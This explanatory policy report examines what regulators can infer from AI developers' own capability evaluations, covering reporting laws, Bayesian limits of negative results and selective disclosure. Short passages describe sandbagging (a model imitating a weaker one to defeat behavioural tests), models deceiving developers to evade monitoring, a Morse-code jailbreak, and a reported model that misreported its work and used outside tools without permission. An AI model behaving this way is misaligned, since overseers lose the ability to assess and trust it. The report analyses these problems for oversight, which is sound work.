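# What regulators can infer from AI developers' own capability evaluations

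## What developers report about their models, and to whom

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on a new model before releasing it. Many of the tests measure abilities that customers will pay for. Others test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, that could contribute to severe harm. The developer publishes the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, when it releases the model. Laws in the European Union and several American states now require this kind of reporting.

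These documents are self-reports. The company that built the model and wants to sell it also chose the tests, ran them and decided how to describe the results. A regulator therefore has to judge how much each one proves.

### How developers test a model

The easiest kind of test to run is a question benchmark, in which a model answers a fixed list of questions and a program scores the answers as a percentage. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark as a common example. Its questions cover knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that might interest an attacker. The benchmark is a proxy because it tests knowledge close to the dangerous kind, without requiring anyone to build anything. Developers can run a benchmark quickly and repeat it on every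 version of a model, but it stops being useful once all the strong models score near the top, and then somebody has to write a harder one.

In an agent task, the model has to get something done. SWE-bench, another of the Forum's examples, gives the model a real problem report from a public software project, along with the code, and the model has to change the code to fix the problem. To do this it needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A test of hacking ability can have the same form, except that the model has to break into a practice computer instead of fixing a bug.

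The third kind of test, the uplift study, measures how much a model helps people. Researchers ask novices to carry out a simulated version of a dangerous procedure, and only some of the novices may use the model. If 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it, the model has tripled the success rate. If each group had only ten people, with one success without the model and three with it, luck could easily explain the same ratio. A good uplift study therefore needs many participants. It also needs expert supervision and time, so developers run far fewer uplift studies than benchmarks.

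All of these tests measure what a model can do, and different tests are needed to measure what it tends to do on its own.

### From test scores to a release decision

Most large developers have a safety framework, a policy that names in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without extra protection. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training create and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

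A typical model report covers these dangers one at a time. For biological weapons, it might describe the feared scenario, list the tests, give the model's scores beside those of an earlier model or human experts, and end with a judgment on whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the developer's framework calls for safeguards, such as refusals and filters, that stop the model from using or sharing the capability. The framework may also call for tighter security around the model or a delay. If the model falls short of the threshold, the developer can release it without those measures.

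How much testing stands behind the verdict varies a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum describes three levels of assessment, and a developer can often stop at the lightest:

- It compares the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the company has already judged safe to release, that may settle the matter.
- It tests for a bottleneck. If experts think that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is what stops most would-be attackers, the developer checks whether the model can make up for that lack.
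- It simulates a large part of the attack from end to end, often with novices as in the uplift study above.

Comparing a new model with an older one takes little work, but any mistake in the older model's assessment carries over. If the company judged last year's model safe based on weak tests, this year's model passes based on those same tests.

### Why a developer might shade the results

Customers want models that write code, do science and work for hours without supervision, so a developer gains from high scores on those abilities and has an incentive to overstate them. A high score on a weapons test can lead a developer to add filters, strengthen security or delay release. Filters turn away some legitimate biologists along with the rare malicious user, security costs money, and a delay gives competitors time, so the developer has an incentive to understate these abilities.

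The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces part of the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers. A company that has signed the Code and finds a model's risks unacceptable must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary. It must also add protections and repeat the risk assessment before proceeding. A company whose assessment finds low risk avoids these burdens.

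The abilities that make a model commercially valuable are often the same ones that raise safety concerns. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks of mathematical reasoning and scientific understanding for comparing models because scores on them correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields. So a report that shows a large advance in scientific reasoning but no change on the biological weapons tests deserves closer scrutiny. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the developer having filtered hazardous material out of the training data, but a reader can reasonably expect to find it in the report.

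A model's dangerous capabilities can also be good advertising for its developer. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, reports that the White House then briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release, but settled in June for a voluntary scheme. It also reports that on June 12 the federal government barred people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. The publicity presumably didn't hurt Anthropic's reputation for technical strength, but another developer could still conclude from these events that being known for a dangerous capability is harmful.

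The discussion below mainly concerns developers understating their models' capabilities, because this error can lead a regulator to believe a dangerous model is harmless. An incentive to understate is not evidence that a particular developer has done so.

### Who must report what

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act imposes the widest duties. It singles out "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market, and presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models. *Article 55* of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists model evaluation first among these companies' duties. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose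 AI obligations under the AI Act*, and became enforceable a year later, according to Euronews's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

The Act leaves the details to the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. A company that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, under Article 55. A company that signs the Code must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the company must set out its evaluation methods and results and justify its decision to proceed.

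The United States has no federal equivalent, and three states have stepped in. California came first, with SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive's unofficial copy of the statute, shows that the law covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and that the heavier duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. When one of these large developers releases a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. Much of that report is routine: the release date, the languages, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. The part that matters here consists of summaries of four things:

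- the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps the developer took under its own safety framework

"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, after a model has given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control.

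SB 53 doesn't prescribe a test. The developer writes the framework, assesses the model under it and summarises the outcome. The state can fine the company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though a vague framework is harder to break. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. How much checking the law makes possible is open to dispute. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* criticises the law because it provides no power to block a release, requires no audit and creates no dedicated regulator. The analysis scores the law against principles that not everyone will share, but the three gaps are clear from the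 statute itself.

SB 53 also forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban deters lying, but it does much less to make developers search thoroughly for evidence of risk. A company that tests a model half-heartedly, gets a low score and reports it accurately has probably broken no rule, unless a court finds it unreasonable to draw any reassurance from such limited testing.

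New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the same transparency report as California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The main difference is a dedicated office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

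Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. The summaries in the transparency report required by the law must be machine-readable, to make developers' claims easier to verify. From January 1, 2028, large developers must also pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. Illinois is the first state to require such an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). CSIS reports that an early version of the New York bill required outside evaluation and that the California bill gained a similar clause in July 2025, but both clauses were dropped from the final texts.

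### What the public sees and what a regulator sees

| | Anyone can read | Only the government receives | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (companies that signed the Code) | Summaries of the safety framework and Model Report, "as necessary" | The full framework and Model Report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California | Safety framework and transparency report, with redactions | Regular summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | 15 days |
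| New York (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois (framework and audits from January 2028) | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California | 72 hours |

In Europe, the regulator sees far more than the public does. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security law requires, and must keep what it learns confidential. The Act also gives it inspection powers.

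In California, by contrast, when a company releases a model, state officials learn about its capabilities from the same published document as everyone else. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But the text in AGORA gives state officials no express power to demand that version or the underlying test results.

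Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from disclosure under the state's public-records law. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so it can use a powerful model internally for months without telling the public anything about it or telling the state more than the summaries contain.

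Incident reports fill only part of this gap. All three state laws define critical safety incidents to include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The state therefore learns of deception in such an evaluation only if the developer includes it in its own summary.

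The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. Participation is voluntary, and no federal statute requires a developer to hand over a model or its test results.

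## What a test result can and cannot show

Suppose a developer asks a new model to break into a practice computer, and the model succeeds. The developer now knows that the model can break into that kind of computer, given those tools and that much time. If the model fails, it may lack the skill, or it may have had a poor prompt or too few attempts, and the developer can't tell which from the failure alone.

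### Ruling in and ruling out

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound, because better tools, further training or a new way of prompting may turn a failure into a success. Researchers have measured large gains of this kind on unchanged models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also concludes that current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability. Its example is a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the release, presumably because nobody had thought to try it.

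A success is also limited, because it shows only that the model has the ability the developer tested. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, it will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. But attackers face problems from outside the set, and the model might do better or worse on those. The regulator therefore needs a further argument to conclude that the model is dangerous.

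*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. This is right for tests that are much easier than the real task. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through making one, and a model that can answer them may still be no help in a laboratory. The reasoning fails if some route to the dangerous outcome doesn't require the tested skill. When a test is hard, a regulator can learn a lot from a success but much less from a failure.

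### How much a negative result should change a regulator's mind

A failure counts against a capability only to the extent that the test would have found it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. It needs three numbers:

- the prior, $p$: the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability
- the sensitivity, $s$: the probability that the test detects the capability in a model that has it
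- the false alarm rate, $f$: the probability of a positive result from a model that lacks the capability, for instance because the answers had leaked into its training data

After a negative result, the probability that the model has the capability is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

In an invented example, the prior is 30% and the false alarm rate is 5%. Out of 1,000 models like the one under test, 300 would have the capability and 700 would lack it. A test with 90% sensitivity misses 30 of the 300 and correctly clears 665 of the 700. So 695 models get a negative result, and 30 of them, or about 4%, have the capability. If the sensitivity is only 50%, the test misses 150 of the 300, so 150 of the 815 models with a negative result have the capability, or about 18%.

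The same arithmetic works for positive results:

| Sensitivity | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 89% | 4% |
| 50% | 81% | 18% |
| 20% | 63% | 27% |
| 5% | 30% | 30% |

If false alarms are rare, a positive result from a mediocre test is nearly as convincing as one from an excellent test, but a negative result is much less convincing. A regulator who doesn't know a test's sensitivity can therefore still learn a lot from a positive result, but can't tell whether a negative one should lower the probability to 4% or leave it near 30%.

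The same formula applies to Righetti's easy tests. Suppose 99% of dangerous models pass a quiz, but so do half of the harmless ones. The probability that a model is dangerous then falls below 1% if it fails the quiz and rises only to 46% if it passes.

The prior matters as well. If a regulator starts at 60% because the model has just made a large advance in general biology, a negative result from the test with 90% sensitivity leaves the probability at about 14%. Bayes' rule can't settle whether 4% or 14% is low enough for a release, because that depends on the harm in question.

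### Where the sensitivity figure comes from

A developer can measure a test's sensitivity directly by running it on models that have the capability and counting how many it detects. For the most worrying capabilities, there may be no such models, or none that the developer can recognise. In practice, the developer estimates sensitivity from the effort that went into the test.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers can justify such an estimate more easily for some dangers than for others. To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than likely attackers could. A developer can give them advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if someone steals the model. The evaluators may still get more out of it than an amateur would,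 but less than a well-funded state. To assess whether a model might cause harm on its own initiative, evaluators have to get close to the true limit of its ability, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to show that they have.

A model might also hold back. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that a model can reply as a weaker model would if it can tell apart everything its evaluator can and knows how the evaluator perceives its answers. If the imitation is exact, no behavioural test can expose it. A weaker model can't pass as a stronger one to a sharper evaluator, because it has to answer inputs it can't tell apart in the same way, and the evaluator will notice. Mahran concludes that any argument from behavioural tests that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model cooperated. The bottom row of the table above represents a perfect imitator, which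 produces a positive result no more often than a harmless model does, so testing leaves the regulator's estimate at 30%. The theorem concerns what is possible in principle and doesn't show that any existing model could compute such an imitation, let alone that one does.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) responds to these worries with practical advice to treat every score as a lower bound and keep a conservative safety margin above it. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how wide the margin should be. That depends on how much ability the test is likely to have missed, so the sensitivity problem remains.

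### When the developer picks the result

So far the developer has run one test and reported it. Suppose instead that the developer tries five setups, each with a different prompt and scaffold, and that each has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate. If any setup finds nothing, the developer publishes one such result and leaves out the other four setups.

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 300 have the capability, and all five setups detect it in 0.9^5, or 59%, of those. In the other 123 or so, at least one setup misses it, so the developer has a negative result to publish. Practically all of the 700 harmless models also yield at least one negative result. The regulator therefore sees about 823 reassuring reports, 123 of them about models that have the capability, so the probability that a model has the capability after such a report is about 15%. Every fact in the report is true,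 but a regulator who takes it at face value would put the probability at 4%.

In about four-fifths of those 123 cases, only one setup missed the capability, so the developer also has four positive results that it didn't publish. If the regulator could see all five results, the probability that the model has the capability would be above 99.9%. The more setups a developer tries, the less the regulator can infer from the selected result. With 20 setups, the probability after the report is about 27%, hardly below the starting point.

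This calculation assumes that the setups are independent, so that for a given model, a miss by one setup makes a miss by another no more likely. Real setups share staff, tools and ideas, so they tend to miss together. If all five always give the same result, they amount to a single test, choosing which result to publish makes no difference, and the probability is 4% again. For most real tests, it is probably between 4% and 15%. But dependence also makes an honest report weaker evidence. If five independent setups all found nothing and the developer published all five results, the formula would give a probability of about 1 in 180,000. Regulators should not believe such a figure for real tests, because one shared blind spot could explain all five results.

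A developer can bias its results without intending to deceive anyone. A team that gets a surprising positive result may suspect a bug and change the setup until the result goes away, without giving negative results the same scrutiny. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to do well on ordinary benchmarks, and warns that something similar could happen with safety tests.

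### Zero successes in a limited number of attempts

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers often repeat a task. Suppose the model fails all 20 attempts. Its true success rate might be zero, or it might be low enough that 20 attempts produced no success. If the true rate is $r$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of 20 failures in a row is $(1-r)^{20}$. This probability is 5% when $r$ is about 14%, which statisticians call the 95% upper limit. A model with a higher success rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

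A success rate of 14% could be quite useful to an attacker. Someone who can try ten times and recognise a success would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

Doctors have the same problem with rare complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was written for surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. It recommends approximating the upper limit on the event rate as $3/n$ after zero events in $n$ cases. The rule is given for more than 30 cases. At 20 it yields 15%, slightly above the exact figure.

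*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the exact method to tests that check whether a model will produce harmful text. Zero harmful outputs from 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the model's true rate of harmful outputs. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, testing the model with the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT will produce no harmful outputs 73% of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to below 5%, compared with 299 for a true rate of 1 in 100. These rates reflect a model's willingness to produce harmful text as well as its ability, but the arithmetic is the same for any event that never occurred during testing.

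To do this calculation, a regulator has to know what the developer counted, and model reports differ on this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares the earliest suitable document it found from each of several developers:

- OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task.
- Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, so a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.
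- Google's Gemini report also required only one success per challenge, but the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on difficulty.

The comparison shows why a bare "0%" is hard to interpret, although it can't show how common each practice is because it covers only one document per developer. Without the number of attempts or a rounding rule, the reader can't be sure that the model never succeeded, since 1 success in 300 also rounds to 0%. The reader also needs to know how the attempts were spread across tasks. Twenty failures at one task limit the plausible success rate for that task only, while one failure at each of 20 tasks gives some evidence about the average success rate across tasks of that kind.

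Evaluations of long tasks rest on further assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calculates limits on an agent's chance of finishing a task with many steps within a given number of attempts. It warns that audits don't test the assumptions behind these limits, and that different assumptions may substantially change the number of attempts an auditor can certify as safe.

More attempts reduce sampling error, but they don't improve elicitation. If a model fails 10,000 times with a bad prompt, a regulator can be very confident that it fails with that prompt, but it might still succeed with a better one.

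### Why silence should count as bad news

A regulator can treat a report with suspicion. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, a suspicious buyer can force a self-interested seller to reveal everything.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many it holds. The label may be vague but not false. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by stating the exact number.

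Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing their grades too. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, so the next group reveals theirs, and so on down to the lowest grades.

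Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a seller with several pieces of data, and mentions a regulated firm and its regulator as another case. In Milgrom's model, when the reader can take in only some of the data, the seller reports the most favourable items and the reader assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A regulator who receives only a summary, as in California, could make the same assumption about the results left out.

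In the example with five setups, suppose the regulator knows that the developer ran all five but sees only one result, which is negative. The regulator should assume that the other four were positive, which means that the model almost certainly has the capability. A developer with five negative results would publish all five to avoid that conclusion, so developers would gain nothing by reporting selectively.

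### Why silence can still work

The argument rests on strong assumptions. The seller can't lie, which laws against false statements make somewhat realistic, and the buyer can check statements at no cost. Most importantly, the buyer knows what information the seller has. Milgrom's model explicitly assumes that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know."

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't hurt the business. One answer, in Smith's account, is that some managers have no information and can't prove it. Investors then can't tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or has bad news, so they allow for both possibilities, which protects managers with bad news.

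If one student in five has no grades yet and can't prove it, unravelling stops at about 2.62. Students with grades above that level reveal them, and those with grades below it, about 31% of the students who have grades, stay silent. The employer values all the silent students at 2.62, though the ones hiding their grades average 2.31.

AI evaluations fit Dye's model well. Developers run few uplift studies, so if a report doesn't contain one, the developer may never have run one, or may have run one and disliked the result. Similarly, the regulator in the earlier example can't tell how many setups a developer ran. Suppose it thinks that half of all developers run one setup and report it whatever the result, while the other half run five and publish a negative result if they get one. A report of a single negative result then leaves the probability at about 10%. If the regulator knew that a developer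 had run only one setup and would have reported any result, the probability would be 4%, so other developers' selective reporting makes that developer's result less reassuring.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can then run more in private and reveal only the results it likes. If the reader knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the sender can remove any suspicion that it is hiding results by running that many, even pointless ones, and revealing them all. But if the reader is unsure enough about the maximum, and the sender could gain from revealing an extra favourable result, the sender is always worse off than if it could promise not to run extra experiments. A developer with a harmless model therefore has its own reason to want a reliable record of its tests, which advance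 registration could provide.

A report that includes a few unfavourable results may still be incomplete. In the model in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the sender, here the developer, does well by choosing a flattering claim and then publishing a large body of real data that resembles what honest reporting would produce if the claim were true. Such a selection would contain some bad results, because readers expect them. Having more data to choose from helps the sender, so developers have a reason to run more tests than they need when the tests are cheap, as question benchmarks are.

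Silence can have other causes. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists two more obstacles to unravelling: disclosure may be costly, and readers may be naive. The first matters for weapons tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers and other evaluators withhold some chemical and biological results entirely because they are sensitive. A regulator who treated every such gap as an admission would penalise evaluators for being cautious. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) illustrates the second with nutrition labels. When labelling is voluntary, makers of healthy food tend to disclose and makers of unhealthy food often don't, which can continue only if enough shoppers fail to infer that unlabelled food is probably unhealthy.

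### The facts a regulator needs

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review those assumptions. McCaslin and colleagues provide a detailed checklist for evaluation reports. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, they recommend giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then adds a statement to the report. Their checklist covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a developer could meet every item with a clear report on a weak test.

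Based on these two proposals and the calculations above, a regulator should know the following before giving much weight to a negative result:

- which threat the test represents, and why a model that fails the test would also fail at the real task
- what result would have ruled the capability in or out, and whether the developer decided this before seeing any results
- every setup, model version and run that the developer tried, including those missing from the report
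- the exact version of the model that took the test, and which safeguards were active, since a refusal can look like inability
- what prompts, tools, computing time and extra training the testers used, and how this compares with what a capable attacker could manage
- the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, the raw count of successes and the resulting upper limit
- how people or models that do have the capability score on the same test, which is the nearest thing to a measurement of its sensitivity
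- what grounds the developer has for believing that the model was trying

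## Four views of what a developer's report is worth

Suppose a developer reports that its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. The regulator doesn't know how sensitive the tests were, or how many other tests the developer ran, but it still has to decide how far to believe the report. People who study AI policy have given four main answers:

- The report is informative as it stands, as long as the law punishes false statements and the public can read it.
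- It becomes informative once a reporting standard makes the developer describe its methods.
- It deserves trust only after outsiders have checked it against the company's confidential information.
- It can't show that a strong model is harmless, because no test before release can yet do that, whoever runs it.

### Disclosure backed by law and publicity

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the forerunner of the state's current AI law, SB 53. The vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum. Newsom then asked a group of academics how the state should proceed. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which shaped SB 53.

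Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do. They therefore want the state to make companies publish what they know and to make sure that others can check it.

The doctrine draws on industries that misled the public about their own research. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. Tobacco companies confirmed in private that smoking was harmful but paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the evidence. Because the companies' scientists were right and their public statements were wrong, there is reason to trust companies' expertise but verify what they say publicly. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't attribute the same motives to AI companies.

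Publishing a report puts some pressure on a company even when no official checks the contents. Journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, and a published claim gives them something to test. If the harm leads to a lawsuit, the company has to defend what it wrote. Employees can also report a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy, but whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and such a release might not be illegal. SB 53 makes it illegal for large developers, so an employee who reports one is better protected.

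The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they told the public. Bommasani and colleagues report average scores of 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures taken against them. They think disclosure would take fairly little extra work, since companies already produce much of this information for their own use.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, go further, arguing that developers "face only weak incentives to mislead" because published documents form a written record. If a safety claim later turns out to be false or incomplete, regulators can hold the company to what it wrote. This seems right for specific claims. A company that reports no successes in 20 attempts at a named task takes a real risk if the report is false. The argument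 is weaker for a chief executive's claim that a model is "safe", which contains almost nothing that anyone could refute.

Charnock and colleagues make this argument about models that companies use internally, where it is weakest. Thousands of people can try a released model, so one of them may discover a capability that the developer understated. Hardly anyone outside the company can try an internal model, and they admit that a developer could understate its risks if nobody is able to check. They also mention that a duty to disclose may discourage a company from examining its internal governance too closely, for fear of having to publish what it finds. The same fear could discourage it from running a demanding capability test.

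### What OpenAI did with two unwelcome results

Two decisions by OpenAI in September 2026 give the disclosure view some support. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it announced that this was its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, and it strengthened the model's protections because of this result. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

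Then, on September 28, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Zeff called the cancellation a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

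So a company's own tests can stop a product weeks before its launch, but this case is weaker evidence about capability reports. The tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed measured what the model tends to do, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to take them seriously, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work. California's law played no obvious part either, since it required no transparency report on a model that OpenAI never released.

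The cybersecurity result is more relevant. It concerned a dangerous capability, and the company gave something up by acting on it. It also fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a positive result is convincing even if the regulator knows little about the test. But a developer that publishes one bad result may have others that it hasn't published, and neither decision helps a regulator estimate how many.

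### The case against relying on disclosure

The main reply is *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI calls the law a good first step but objects that it provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The state would learn of a breach from the press, a whistleblower or its own attorney general's suspicions, so it would probably catch only flagrant cases.

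ARI also thinks SB 53 requires very little of companies. A developer that considers catastrophic risks unimportant could publish a framework that promises to do essentially nothing about them. If it makes a stronger promise and regrets it, it can publish a new version without the promise. The law also doesn't require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovers from a model already in use.

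The fines are also small. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which the heavier duties begin. If the state caught one breach in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, and delaying a major model presumably costs far more. The written record must therefore deter companies mainly through lawsuits and damage to their reputations, which also depend on somebody discovering the breach.

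Defenders of the law can answer that it was never supposed to be enough. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, presents SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that makes companies produce evidence helps the government write better rules later. But ARI has the stronger argument on verification, at least for now, because the state has no express power to demand the underlying test results. *Trust but Verify* itself calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

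Some of the people who worked on the Carnegie report have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another co-writer, has moved to the California office that receives developers' summaries of internal risks. Readers should know about these moves, though they don't affect whether the report's argument is correct.

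### A standard that forces out the method

McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote the STREAM reporting standard, think a reader can't do much with a score alone. A scientific paper is credible because it gives enough detail for others to criticise and repeat the work. Companies often present their model reports in the style of scientific papers, but the reports frequently leave out basic facts about the method.

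For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used ProtocolQA, a public benchmark of questions about laboratory procedures, but turned the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, so it was probably an improvement. But a reader who didn't know about the change and compared o3's score with other models' scores on the original questions would underrate o3.

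Other omissions are simpler. A company may write that its model scored above the human average without saying whether the humans were virologists or undergraduates. It may report a low score without giving enough information to tell whether the model lacked the ability, was poorly prompted, or refused to answer.

This argument doesn't depend on distrusting the developer. McCaslin and colleagues observe that companies write model reports on tight commercial schedules, with contributions from several in-house teams and outside evaluators. People working under that pressure make mistakes and forget things. A checklist helps them remember what to include, and many of the items take only a few sentences. A government that misreads a vague report may as easily be too cautious as too relaxed, and better reporting can correct either error.

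This approach is modeled on medicine, where journals and researchers adopted common rules for reporting clinical trials. If AI had similar rules, a regulator could estimate a test's sensitivity from the developer's report instead of guessing, as it often has to do today.

McCaslin and colleagues warn against using their standard to judge whether a model is safe, because it measures the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. They wrote the first version for chemical and biological benchmarks and don't consider it sufficient for uplift studies.

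The harder problem is that the developer still describes its own methods. It can describe one setup perfectly without mentioning that it tried four others. Outsiders can't always check by repeating the test, because some tests use private versions of a model or private scaffolds. McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a very detailed report won't make those results repeatable.

### Checking from inside the company

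In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude that someone other than the developer has to check. They point out that outsiders scrutinise consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains more rigorously than they scrutinise AI. They want auditors to have "deep, secure access to non-public information", such as a model's internals, records of its training and of the company's computing time, and interviews with staff.

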